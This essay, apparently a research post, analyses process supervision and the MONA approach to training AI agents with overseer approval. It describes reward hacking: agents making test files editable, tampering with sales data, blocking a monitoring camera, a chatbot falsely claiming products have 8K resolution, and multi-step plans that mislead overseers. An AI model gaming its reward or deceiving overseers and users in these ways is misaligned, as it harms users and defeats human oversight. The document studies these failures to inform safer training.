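Researchers who train models to solve mathematics problems use nearly the same construction and call it process supervision. Labelling reasoning steps by hand is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with an automatic procedure. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they take a problem with a known answer and a partial solution that ends with the step in question. A second model, the completer,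 finishes the solution eight times. If three of the eight attempts reach the known answer, the step's score is

c = correct completions / all completions = 3/8 = 0.375

This score estimates a Q-value. Let the reward be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, with no discounting. The expected return from taking step *a* in state *s*, if the completer μ does the rest, is then the probability that the completer gets the answer right:

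Qᵘ(s, a) = P(correct answer | s, a, and μ finishes)

Each completion is a random draw that succeeds with probability Qᵘ, so the share of successes equals Qᵘ on average. With N completions, the typical error is √(Qᵘ(1 − Qᵘ)/N), or about 0.17 when Qᵘ is 0.375 and N is 8. The completer does the job of the frozen loan reader. The score is the share of completions that succeed after the step, and nobody judges whether the step itself makes sense.

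*Math-Shepherd* trained its reward model on a cruder label, which calls a step good if at least one of the eight completions succeeds. A step with a true Q of 0.1 is labeled good about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and a step with a Q of 0.375 about 98% of the time. The label loses much of the information in the share of completions that succeed, but it still depends only on outcomes.

A later paper, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), reduced the computation this procedure needs by using binary search to find the first mistake in a solution. A "mistake" here means the point after which the completer stops succeeding. The completer starts from the middle, and if every attempt fails, the mistake probably lies in the first half. For a solution of 32 steps, this takes about five rounds of completions instead of 32.

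The scores are useful, though *Math-Shepherd* accepts that they are noisy. In its tests, a version of the open model Mistral-7B initially solved 77.9% of the school mathematics problems in a standard test set. Reinforcement learning raised this to 81.8% with a reward model that judged only whole solutions, and to 84.1% with step scores. Hacking matters less here than in the loan task because a correct final answer is close to what the developers want, though not all they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewarding checkable answers while ignoring the steps encourages models to guess and to make up their reasoning. A completion that guesses correctly counts towards a step's score as much as one that reasons correctly.

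Farquhar and colleagues cite *Math-Shepherd* as an example of the step-level feedback that MONA rules out. However, the January 2025 survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* describes averaging simulated outcomes as one of the most widely used ways to label reasoning steps automatically.

It is harder to establish how companies score the individual actions of their commercial agents, because they treat much of their training as proprietary. Even the MONA paper withholds details of its reinforcement learning procedure. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe training on automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, as an established approach in mathematics and programming. They list rewriting the tests and exploiting logs among the ways agents game their rewards. Scoring each step by the share of sampled completions that pass would also reward earlier actions that make such gaming possible. Suppose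 that three of eight completions pass the tests after an honest debugging step, giving it a score of 0.375. If the agent instead makes the test files editable, and the completer edits them so that all eight completions pass, that step scores 1. Making the files editable would not raise the score if the completer never changed the tests.

### Approval given after the fact

A human overseer's approval can reflect outcomes if the overseer waits to see them. In the 2020 debate, Shah pointed out that developers could record a whole trajectory, show the overseer how it ended, and then ask for approval of each action. Training would still reinforce each action only by its own score. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and thought it would remove part of the disadvantage he saw in approval, since an overseer could judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after somebody had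 tried it.

He also thought that it removed the protection. Suppose an agent's first ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking that the final state is wonderful. An overseer who reviews the whole trajectory will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the same actions if the overseer gave a large reward at the end. The difference is that the overseer, rather than the learning algorithm, now assigns credit to each action.

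Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that long before judging. But he thought any comparison should give both methods the same information. Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't use their rewards until a trajectory is over, so their overseers could wait as well. Ngo concluded that semi-myopia eases some of his worries about competitiveness but is more open to manipulation.

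Waiting can also expose manipulation. In Ngo's example, an agent changes its plan as soon as the overseer starts paying closer attention, which suggests that the earlier plan was manipulative and deserves a low score. Looking back helps if the overseer sees something that the agent couldn't arrange. In the feedback form example, an overseer who sees only the final mark of 9 will approve of the soft form in retrospect, but one who sat at the back of the hall and couldn't hear the speakers will mark down both the form and the booking.

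Shah later suggested a compromise for agents that operate a computer. In the discussion of the MONA post by Farquhar and colleagues, he recommended showing the overseer only the immediate next state. His example was an agent booking a restaurant table that clicks on "Menu" instead of "Book". An inattentive overseer might approve the click, but would see the mistake once the menu appeared. He thought this was mostly safe and likely to prevent many silly errors. Another participant suggested also letting the overseer undo the action.

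Showing the overseer the next state gives the agent a reason to control how the next screen looks, but not the one after that. The agent could earn approval with a fake confirmation page, but not with a trick that takes effect ten screens later. The benefit is also limited to immediate results. After the agent sends an email, the next state shows that it was sent, but not the reply that Ngo's overseer wanted to see. What the next state shows depends on the size of a step. In the same discussion, Shah suggested that one step might contain about 100 small actions, such as clicks, in which case the next state would show their combined result.

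How far an overseer can safely look ahead therefore depends on how soon a hack can increase reward. The DeepMind gridworld is a rough parallel, although the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimised, not how much the overseer saw. In one version with four semi-translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, it could optimise over a longer horizon before it learned to hack. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in practice nobody knows how complicated the hack will be.

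### The case for hindsight

Keeping results out of the score also has a drawback, which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out to measure. If people rate advice before acting on it, an AI system can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. An overseer who forecasts results can be influenced in the same way, because the forecast depends partly on what the agent has told them.

Liang and colleagues formalise the value a person expects after a conversation as an average over possible states of the world, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The conversation shapes those beliefs. In their alternative, a separate world model simulates what happens after the person acts, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a rating. The world model doesn't receive the conversation as input, so its predictions may be wrong, but the system can't use the conversation to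 bias them in its own favour. The conversation can still affect the result through what the person decides to do.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in an online shop. It could see the features of three products, such as the resolution of a television, while the customer had to ask. A larger language model played the customers, simulated the results and supplied the ratings. A customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. If they bought a suitable one, their utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. For example, paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough gave a utility of 0.8.

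When chatbots were trained on customers' immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while customers' true utility fell, eventually below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off leaving the shop. When customers instead rated the chatbot after learning something about how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and utility rose together, and utility ended above zero. In one example, a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution when none was available. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the models had it, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. Although the training covered only shopping, the chatbots trained with hindsight also did better on general tests of truthfulness than those trained on immediate ratings, which scored below the original model. In a study with human participants, people gained more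 and were more satisfied with the chatbots trained with hindsight.

This construction closely resembles the frozen loan reader. In both, the system produces a text, someone else acts on it, and the result determines the score. This made the shop chatbot more honest and the loan agent less honest, probably because the experiments measured different things. Utility in the shop depends on what the customer wanted, so the chatbot can raise it only by steering people to suitable products. The loan reward measures agreement with biased decisions, so the agent raises it by steering the reader towards the bias. With hindsight, the overseer doesn't have to predict results, but someone still has to measure them correctly.

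The world model would also be harder to keep separate from the output of an agent that acts. The shop chatbot only talks, so a simulation can leave out what it said and still be accurate about televisions. A simulation of the workshop has to include the feedback form the agent wrote, because participants will fill it in.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering a customer is a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to prevent. For future superhuman systems, they think it safer to keep results out of approval and to deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as better tools for overseers. This is reasonable if those tools work. Until they do, Liang and colleagues' results complicate the ranking of the six constructions. The ranking orders them from safe to unsafe against multi-step hacks, but an overseer who relies on forecasts is the easiest to win over with an attractive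 description.

### Learned approval in the camera gridworld

The gridworld provides a case where approval computed from results caused no hacking. The standard board is four squares by four, with a hole in the bottom left corner and a camera that looks along the bottom row towards the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, or after 50 moves. An agent that pushes in one box after 10 moves earns 0.90, while one that first blocks the camera and gets two boxes in after 25 moves earns 1.75.

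To compute the exact approval, Farquhar and colleagues used a program that worked out in full how each situation would end under a well-behaved policy, so the approval depended on simulated results. They obtained this policy by optimising for a different reward, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further one. The policy never pushes in a second box, even with the camera blocked, so blocking the camera gains it nothing. Unlike the frozen loan reader, this policy could not be led into completing a hack.

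Nobody has such a policy for a real task, so Heath tried to learn approval from examples by training two simple classifiers on sampled trajectories. Given a moment, position and action, one classifier estimates the probability of the intended behaviour and the other estimates the probability of a hack. Approval is the first probability minus the second, so an action with estimates of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.3. The second classifier has to learn what hacking looks like, so this is an easier case than the one MONA was designed for, where the overseer can't recognise the hack.

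The best of these agents, whose classifiers had learned from 512 examples, never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. None of Heath's runs lasted longer than 3,072 steps. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes of 50 moves each, compared with about 20,000 in a DeepMind run. It had hardly begun to learn the task. Its average true return was −0.363, compared with −0.50 for an agent that wandered for all 50 moves without pushing in a box.

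The absence of hacking therefore can't show that learned approval is safe, because the hack requires blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one. The poor performance also can't show that learned approval is too weak to train a capable agent. Heath acknowledges that longer training might produce competence or bring the hacking back, and that most results come from a single run per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

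Two short control runs would make the pilot easier to interpret. If agents trained ordinarily for 1,536 steps don't hack either, the zero hacking rate is due to the short training, not the approval. If agents given exact approval for 1,536 steps also fail at the task, the 11.9% isn't evidence against the classifiers. Heath also proposes testing approval computed from sampled completions, first with the overseer's policy generating the completions and then with the agent's own.

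## Does retraining the overseer turn approval back into outcome optimization?

Heath's classifiers learned from one set of examples and stayed fixed while the agent trained. Developers who rely on an overseer for months will want to correct it, and the obvious way is to compare its scores with actual outcomes. MONA's theorem applies to a single run with a fixed overseer. Even if it holds in every run, updating the overseer on outcomes between runs can lead agents to learn the same long plans over a series of runs as they would under ordinary reinforcement learning.

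### How myopic rounds add up to a long plan

Let πₖ be the agent's policy in round k. Developers let it act, measure the return that followed each action, and fit the overseer to those returns. With enough data, the overseer's score becomes the Q-function of that policy:

Mₖ(s, a) = expected return from taking a in s and then following πₖ

They then freeze the overseer and train the agent myopically on its scores:

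πₖ₊₁(s) = the action with the highest Mₖ(s, a)

Let Vₖ(s) be the return that πₖ earns from state s onwards. This is the average of Mₖ over the actions πₖ takes there, and the highest score can't be lower than the average. An agent that makes the new choice once and then goes back to its old policy therefore earns at least Vₖ(s). The same holds in every later state, so an agent that makes the new choice throughout does at least as well again:

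Vₖ(s) ≤ Mₖ(s, πₖ₊₁(s)) ≤ Vₖ₊₁(s)

Farquhar and colleagues use this result, the policy improvement theorem, to show that a single round of MONA can improve on an expert. Repeating the round gives policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When a round brings no improvement in any state, Vₖ(s) equals the highest Mₖ(s, a) in every state, which is the Bellman equation for the best possible policy. With finitely many states and actions, the loop must reach this point, because every earlier round improves the policy and there are finitely many policies. The final policy has the highest measured return, whether or not that return comes from a hack.

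The sales forecast shows how this happens. Suppose delivering now gives a reward of 40 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Setting up leads to state B, where working gives a reward of 10 and tampering gives a measured reward of 100 but is worth 0. At first the agent tampers 10% of the time in B, so its average measured return there is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19.

| Round | Behaviour in B when developers measure it | Score for "set up" | Score for "deliver now" | What the agent learns |
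|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tampers 10% of the time | 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 | 40 | Deliver now; tamper if ever in B |
| 2 | Always tampers | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 40 | Set up, then tamper |

In round 1, the agent learns to tamper in B because that action scores 100 by itself. The hack looks harmless because at this point the agent prefers to deliver. In round 2, the agent learns to set up because the refitted overseer rates that step at 90. Neither round gave a step credit for a later reward; the refit connected the two steps. The final policy is worth 0 to the client, who would have got 40 from immediate delivery.

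This happens only if the agent keeps exploring. If it never sets up again after round 1, the developers get no new returns from B, the overseer's score for setting up stays at 17.1, and the agent goes on delivering. Occasional visits to B are enough, even if the agent still tries honest work there one time in ten. Its average return in B is then 91, and setting up scores 81.9.

Longer hacks can take more rounds of retraining. If each of five steps looks unattractive to the overseer until the agent reliably takes the next one, the loop may need about five rounds. This gives people more time to notice the problem than a single run of ordinary training would, but the loop still moves toward the hack.

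### Refitted overseers in practice

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, built this loop deliberately and called it policy iteration. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter language model, played a text game of household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, it made 10,000 attempts. A second model learned to predict the average return that followed each action, and the agent then learned to choose actions with high predictions, one turn at a time. Over three rounds, its success rate on unseen games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%.

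The game rewards the agent for completing the chore, which leaves little room for hacking. The figures therefore show how much capability retraining the overseer a few times can add, but not what happens when the measure used for retraining is faulty.

Choudhury's experiments help explain why developers would want to retrain the overseer. When Choudhury kept training an agent against one fixed overseer, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 steps, from 82% to 70%, while the overseer's scores kept rising. The agent had learned to hack the overseer by choosing actions it overrated. Retraining the overseer on fresh attempts reduced the problem and let the agent improve further, but such retraining also makes a different kind of hacking possible.

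A later method with the same name as Choudhury's, *AgentPRM* (2025), produces such scores with less computation. It estimates a step's long-term promise partly from the estimated value of the steps that follow, so it relies less on running many attempts to the end.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found another reason to keep updating. Their critic is a model that reads an agent's attempt and writes a diagnosis, after which the agent tries again. Early in training the agent makes crude mistakes, and later it makes subtle ones, so the comments of a frozen critic become less useful. Li and colleagues therefore train the critic alongside the agent and reward it for the improvement that follows its advice. If the agent's score rises from s₀ to s₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic earns roughly

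ln((1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁))

A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.69, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06, so the formula encourages the critic to look for small flaws in good attempts. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, the method averaged 77.9 across four sets of tasks, compared with 70.6 for standard reinforcement learning.

This critic gives advice rather than approval, but training would make it vulnerable to the same problem. In the sales example, "edit the file of past sales" would be the highest-scoring advice it could give. The formula may even make this worse, since honest work often can't earn the last few points on a faulty measure.

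### Selection by results

Developers can select for results without fitting any score to them, by training several agents, running a benchmark, and keeping the best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested how this kind of selection affects myopic learners. Their agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting raised its present reward by half a point and lowered its next one by a full point. A learner with its discount factor γ set to zero ignores future rewards, so it should defect, and simple learners trained on their own did.

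The researchers then trained learners in a population, and at regular intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now cooperated, which meant giving up present reward for a later gain. Each learner's own training was still fully myopic, but selection had favoured those that happened to act in ways that raised their later reward. Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections made the effect stronger.

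Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark result is a milder version of the same process, and Choudhury's algorithm returns the policy that did best on validation tasks. Suppose each of twenty candidates has an independent 1% chance of having learned a multi-step hack, and that any candidate with the hack outscores every honest one on the benchmark. The developer then has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of selecting a hacking agent. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so their chances aren't independent and the real figure could be quite different. Selection can't produce a hack that no candidate has, unless developers keep training the winners.

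Developers select overseers in the same way. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two common tests for models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. In one, the overseer picks the best of eight solutions and earns credit if the final answer is right. In the other, it must find the first wrong step.

| How the overseer learned to score steps | Correct answers when picking from eight | Combined score for finding errors and passing correct work |
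|---|---|---|
| From sampled completions that reached the right answer | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| From human labels of each step | 64.9% | 56.5 |

A developer who used only the first test would choose the overseer that is worse at judging steps. The gap on that test is only one point and may be partly noise, but the gap on the second test is large. Zhang and colleagues traced the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which an outcome-based test counts as successes. Four published overseers gave the final step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Those overseers mostly checked answers, although developers had built them to check reasoning.

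### Overseers who learn what worked

People learn from results even without a refitting procedure. The workshop agent's overseer may at first give soft and thorough feedback forms a 6 each. After a season in which soft forms are followed by marks of 9, the overseer may start giving soft forms an 8 without asking why. Direct evidence about human overseers of AI agents is scarce, but Heath draws a parallel with automated science. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results encourages selective data collection and findings that don't replicate. Checking only whether the experiment followed its registered plan may be so restrictive that nothing is discovered.

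*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) automates a similar practice. A model reads reports of successful and failed attempts and writes new criteria for the judge, each of which must describe behaviour common in the successes and rare or absent in the failures. For example, if success meant a high rating from participants, the criterion "keeps the feedback form short and friendly" would qualify. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), other methods also revise their criteria while the agent is training, in one case using a stored memory of earlier attempts.

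*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a more demanding rule for writing tasks. The critic earns its reward only if another judge finds that the criticism addressed a real weakness, that the writer acted on it, and that the text improved in the way the criticism intended. If that judge is reliable, this makes it harder for the critic to learn a trick that works for an unrelated reason.

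An overseer can also learn from results before the agent's training begins. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether an idea for a machine learning experiment will improve performance, then uses the critic to reward an agent that proposes ideas. The critic makes 16 predictions for each idea, and the reward is 1 if most of them are for an improvement and −1 otherwise. No experiment has to run while the agent trains, so this stage involves no outcomes. But the critic learned what counts as an improvement from a performance measure, and any flaw in that measure could carry over to the agent.

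An overseer trained only on outcomes can still learn to judge the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then judges the final answer. Training rewards only its judgement of the final answer. Trained on 3,200 labelled solutions, this 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on the error-finding test, ahead of every other trained overseer in the comparison and of prompted judges such as Claude-4.7-Opus.

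Checking the steps of a mathematical solution helps the model predict whether the answer is right, so rewarding correct predictions also makes it better at checking, which is usually what developers want. The same incentive would teach an overseer in the sales forecast example to recognise tampering as a sign of success. The damage outcome training does to an overseer therefore depends on what it has to notice to predict the outcome.

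Labels also seem to affect how easily an agent can exploit its overseer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that an overseer trained without labels was more robust to hacking than a supervised one trained on the same data.

### Training the judge on task success

The comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues contain the most direct discussion of retrained overseers. One reader proposed that a weaker, trusted model make the decisions while a stronger model advises it. The stronger model would be rewarded only when the weaker one approved its advice, and the weaker one would learn over time which ideas worked.

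A weaker model trained on task success learns to accept whatever the stronger model proposes, because the stronger model is usually right, so it stops acting as a constraint. One reply called this problem pretty close to fatal. Developers can avoid it by leaving the weaker model untrained, but then they can't use the stronger model as the agent.

The reader answered that blind acceptance would undermine itself, because if every proposal got full marks, the stronger model would have no reason to offer ideas that worked and would drift into impressive-sounding nonsense. In the reader's view, the weaker model could reward only ideas whose success it could predict. Another participant replied that training would still end with the stronger model suggesting the actions that maximise reward and the weaker one carrying them out.

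Both arguments seem right but incomplete. If the weaker model accepted nonsense, its results would suffer, and training would make it select more strictly for good results. In the sales example, it would learn to reject bad data sources and to accept a set-up followed by tampering, whether or not it understood why the latter scores so well.

As a fallback, the reader proposed training the judge much less than the adviser, so that its preferences stayed fairly human. The reply was that this felt safer than heavy training, but "not a lot safer" without a theoretical reason to expect it to work. Training the judge a little would still be worth trying if MONA proved too weak with an untrained judge.

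The effect of retraining the judge "a little" depends on whether the limit applies to each round or to the total. Suppose the judge first scores setting up at 9, based on a forecast of honest work, and each refit moves that score 5% of the way towards the measured 90. After one refit the score is 13.05, well below the 40 for delivering. After ten it is 41.5, so the agent sets up. If developers start each refit from the original judge, the score never rises above 13.05. Limited training is therefore a safeguard only if somebody keeps the original judge and stops small changes from accumulating.

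### The cost of keeping results out

Freezing the overseer stops outcome information from reaching the agent through retraining, but a frozen overseer becomes less reliable as the agent changes, and the agent has more time to find its weaknesses. Developers could stop training before that happens if they knew when to stop. Choudhury trained several overseers on different parts of the data, hoping to detect when the agent had begun to exploit them, but the scores from all of them kept rising. Measuring the agent's actual success does detect it, but a developer who stops training when success peaks is using outcomes to choose a checkpoint. This still lets some outcome information into training, though much less than retraining the overseer does.

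*Reward Engine* (2026) combines freezing a reward while it is in use with occasional repairs. The method tests the reward against counterexamples before use and accepts a repair only if the reward still handles earlier cases correctly. If the method were applied to approval, the stored cases could include tampering that somebody had labelled as bad, and a refit that rated the tampering highly would fail the test. This protects against known hacks but does little about hacks nobody has recognised.

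Long gaps between updates slow the loop and leave time to compare the old overseer with the new one. A jump from 17.1 to 90 in the score for setting up would be a good reason to look at what agents do afterwards. But if the overseer scores millions of different emails, somebody would have to know which scores to compare. The example also needs only two refits, and Choudhury's agent made nearly all its progress in three rounds. A longer gap also means more training against the same flawed overseer.

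Krueger and colleagues tried to break the connection another way, by moving learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investments benefited whichever one came next. This sharply reduced the unwanted cooperation in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

Developers could also require an explanation before the overseer adopts a lesson. To raise the score for soft feedback forms, somebody would have to explain why those forms lead to better workshops, which they don't. But the overseer would also have to reject true lessons that nobody can explain yet, such as the value of AlphaGo's move 37 when it was played. It is also easy to invent a convincing explanation for something that has already worked. *Verify Less, Evolve More* includes an example of a model's reasoning about why an idea succeeded or failed, with the caution that the comparison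 does not validate the causal explanation. An explanation would need its own test, such as a prediction about a case where the trick and the real improvement lead to different results.

### Can an overseer learn facts without learning scores?

A compromise that gives up less would let the overseer learn facts about the world but not which actions scored well. The workshop overseer could learn that hotels near the station now fill up by March, but not that soft forms earned an average of 9. But the average mark is also a fact about the world, so these are not two distinct kinds of statement.

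The two statements do affect the overseer's judgement differently. Someone who learns that participants are easily won over by good coffee has to work out why a soft form would earn a high mark, and can see in the process that the mark has little to do with the talks. Someone given only the average would know that the form earns a high mark, but not why. The overseer can use its own values to decide how to act on the first kind of information, while the second can replace those values.

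Developers could also admit or exclude information according to its source. The causal-path test from MONA's proof, applied across rounds, would admit a hotel's price list, which hardly depends on one agent, and exclude a table of marks from the agent's own workshops. This rule is easier to enforce than one about content, but it would also exclude useful lessons, such as that a hotel has stopped answering the agent's emails. The rule becomes harder to apply as agents do more, since an agent that books a thousand workshops will also affect prices and reviews.

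Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in mathematics. An overseer of reasoning should judge whether a step is correct, whereas a value model estimates the chance that the step will lead to the right answer. To keep the two separate, they used sampled completions only to cross-check a language model that read the solution, and kept a training example when both placed the error at the same step. They kept only about 40% of the examples, but an overseer trained on them found errors far better than one trained on completions alone.

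This works because a step in a proof is right or wrong regardless of what comes after it. An overseer can likewise keep learning to judge some features of an agent's actions without being told how the task turned out, such as whether an email contains a false statement or whether the agent had permission to spend the money. But the usefulness of a hotel deposit depends on what happens later, so an overseer who never learns from results has to keep estimating it from general knowledge.

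## Can an overseer approve a good plan it does not understand?

An overseer who judges steps from general knowledge can reward only the merits they can see with that knowledge. For the workshop agent's overseer, good plans fall into three groups. The overseer would have found familiar plans alone, such as paying the hotel deposit early. They would have missed explainable plans, but recognise them as good once given the reasons. For example, the agent might propose moving the workshop from Monday to Thursday because a trade fair fills the city's hotels until Wednesday, and the overseer can confirm the trade fair's dates in a minute. The overseer can't tell opaque plans from bad ones even after hearing the reasons.

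Approval can teach an agent to make plans that the overseer already knows or can understand once the agent explains them. A plan that needs explaining takes more work, because the agent has to devise it and argue for it, but the overseer can then score it highly before seeing any result. Approval can't teach the agent to make plans that the overseer can't understand even with an explanation. This limit is called the legibility ceiling.

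Even an unbiased and open-minded overseer has such a ceiling. Suppose 100 strange proposals look alike to the overseer. One is worth 100 and each of the others loses 5. An overseer who knows these proportions, but not which proposal is which, can do no better than give each one the average value:

(100 − 99 × 5) / 100 = −3.95

If an ordinary plan is worth 3, the agent learns that plan. If an agent trained on outcomes tried the strange proposals one by one, it would find the good one after about 50 attempts on average and learn to repeat it.

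If the good proposal were worth 1,000, the average would rise to 5.05, and the overseer would prefer any of the strange proposals to the ordinary plan. But the scores still wouldn't identify the good one, and the agent would pick a losing proposal 99 times in 100. An overseer can therefore approve a plan it doesn't understand because such plans are worth the risk on average, but it can't teach the agent which of them is good.

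### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues write that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous AlphaGo's move 37 would turn out to be. Expert players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves like AlphaGo's. If AlphaGo had been trained myopically on those teachers' approval, it would have learned to play different moves.

Top players understood the move only after they saw what it led to, and an overseer who waited that long would be scoring results. In Go, the overseer could instead play out the continuation on a second board, because the rules provide a perfect simulator. But this would bring back the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning if the agent played the continuation, and nobody has a perfect simulator for hotels or aircraft.

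Farquhar and colleagues picture the strategies that human experts understand as the area lit by a spotlight, and MONA keeps the agent inside it. The agent may well be able to think of opaque strategies and reason about them, but it gets no extra approval for using them, and carrying them out usually has some downside. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this rules out "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good" along with the harmful ones.

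They defend the concession by pointing out that outside Go, where the measure of success may be flawed, an opaque plan with a high score may be bad. Suppose an opaque plan brings a gain G if it is good and a loss L if it is bad. Approving it pays on average only if the probability that it is good exceeds

L / (G + L)

If a good plan would gain 10 and a bad one would lose 10, approving a plan is worthwhile only if it has a more than 50% chance of being good. If a bad plan would lose 90, that chance must be more than 90%. Losing a game of Go does little harm, so experimenting with strange moves is worthwhile even at poor odds. The same odds would be unacceptable for an agent with access to a power grid. Farquhar and colleagues say the balance depends on the size of the possible gain and loss, and on how likely training is to find good and bad strategies. That likelihood is hard to estimate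 for plans nobody understands.

They also think that an agent confined to the spotlight could still be strongly superhuman. The workshop agent could telephone 400 hotels in an hour, compare every cancellation clause and redo the budget after each call. A person could follow any one of these steps but could not do them all in that time. This leaves open whether speed and scale are enough to compete with agents trained on outcomes. Speed and scale also make oversight harder in one respect, because an overseer who can follow each step may still lose track of what the steps are for.

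### What the auditor doesn't know

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes argues that auditors don't understand much ordinary good work, so rejecting whatever they don't understand would lose far more than an occasional brilliant move like AlphaGo's move 37, which might be an acceptable loss.

Byrnes compares an approval-trained agent to someone who believes, every time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press send and that their boss will then assign them to heaven or hell based on the draft. The email's effects matter to this person only if the boss foresees them. Likewise, effects the overseer fails to foresee give the agent no reason to act. Byrnes warns against thinking of the agent as an employee who doesn't care about the company, because such an employee still expects to meet the boss next week and still cares a little about how people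 will answer an email.

Byrnes first argues that an auditor may lack the context to recognise a good action. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel (a heat treatment that makes hardened steel less brittle). This might be exactly the right question, perhaps because the agent noticed a weak joint a hundred steps earlier. The auditor, who didn't follow those earlier steps, sees one reasonable question among many. To recognise its value, they would need to know the state of the design and a good deal of metallurgy and aerospace engineering.

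The auditor could catch up by reading the project's history, but if the project has 200 steps and each produces 2,000 words, the record is 400,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 27 hours to read it all, or about 13 hours on average to read up to a randomly chosen step. They would still have to understand what they had read. Byrnes argues that as audits become more thorough, the work involved approaches that of redoing the project.

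Byrnes's argument is weaker when applied to today's agents, because a language model can read the same record in minutes. Byrnes says that his view depends on what future AI systems will be like, and he assumes they will learn as they go, somewhat as human brains do, with one part choosing actions and another learning to predict how well things will turn out. Such a system would keep its understanding of the project internally. An agent built on a language model leaves much of its history in text that an overseer can also read, so the context argument applies only to what the agent has worked out but not written down. Researchers have begun to measure how much that could be.

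The second argument concerns steps an agent takes to find something out. Byrnes imagines an agent developing cheaper lidar, the laser-based distance sensors used in cars. The agent says it isn't certain how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the American laser safety standard for $225. The auditor can look up the price and confirm that the document covers the subject, but can't see whether the agent is really uncertain.

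That uncertainty determines whether the purchase makes sense. Suppose a wrong limit would lead to a redesign costing $10,000, and the standard would prevent the mistake. If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, the standard saves $1,000 on average, $775 more than it costs. If the chance is only 1%, it saves $100 on average, $125 less than it costs. The overseer reads the same proposal in both cases. Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't settle which case applies, because training rewards whatever wording gets the best score, whether or not it is honest.

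An auditor could ask whether they would be uncertain themselves, but Byrnes points out that this can mislead. The agent may know more after months of work on the project, or the auditor may know more because they have extra time for this one step and a lifetime of experience. Rewarding the agent according to the auditor's uncertainty teaches it to request information that an auditor would want, which may not be the information it lacks.

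Myopic training itself offers a partial remedy. Developers could ask the agent for the legal limit and its confidence in the answer, and score this reply only for accuracy against the published standard. Feigning ignorance to justify a later purchase would lower that score, and the agent would get no credit for the purchase at that step. Over many such questions, the auditor would learn how often the agent is right when it reports being 90% sure. The agent's actions don't change the standard, so these checks would keep the results of those actions out of the score. They would help less with questions whose answers depend on what the agent does, such as whether a supplier will deliver late after a change to the order.

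The third argument generalises from move 37. An agent may understand something about the world that its supervisor doesn't, and act well because of it. Byrnes thinks that approval rules out such actions, and that slow, thorough audits with help from other AI systems would reduce this loss but not remove it. He adds that his objections may have good answers that he hasn't found.

### Picking one proposal out of a million

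Byrnes argues that the auditor must do more than confirm that the email to the bolt supplier is reasonable, since thousands of useless emails are reasonable too. The auditor must be able to pick the one proposal that would advance the project out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 that look much like it. Byrnes thinks this is necessary because the agent isn't trying to advance the project, so only the auditor's preference separates the useful email from the rest.

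A simple model shows how much depends on the auditor's judgement. Measure approval and true quality in standard deviations from the average proposal, and suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A proposal with approval *a* then has an expected quality of ρ*a*. Among 1,000 independent proposals, the highest approval is about 3.24 on average, so

expected quality of the top-rated proposal = 3.24ρ

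Among a million proposals, the highest approval averages about 4.86.

| Correlation between approval and quality | Expected quality, best-rated of 1,000 | Expected quality, best-rated of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

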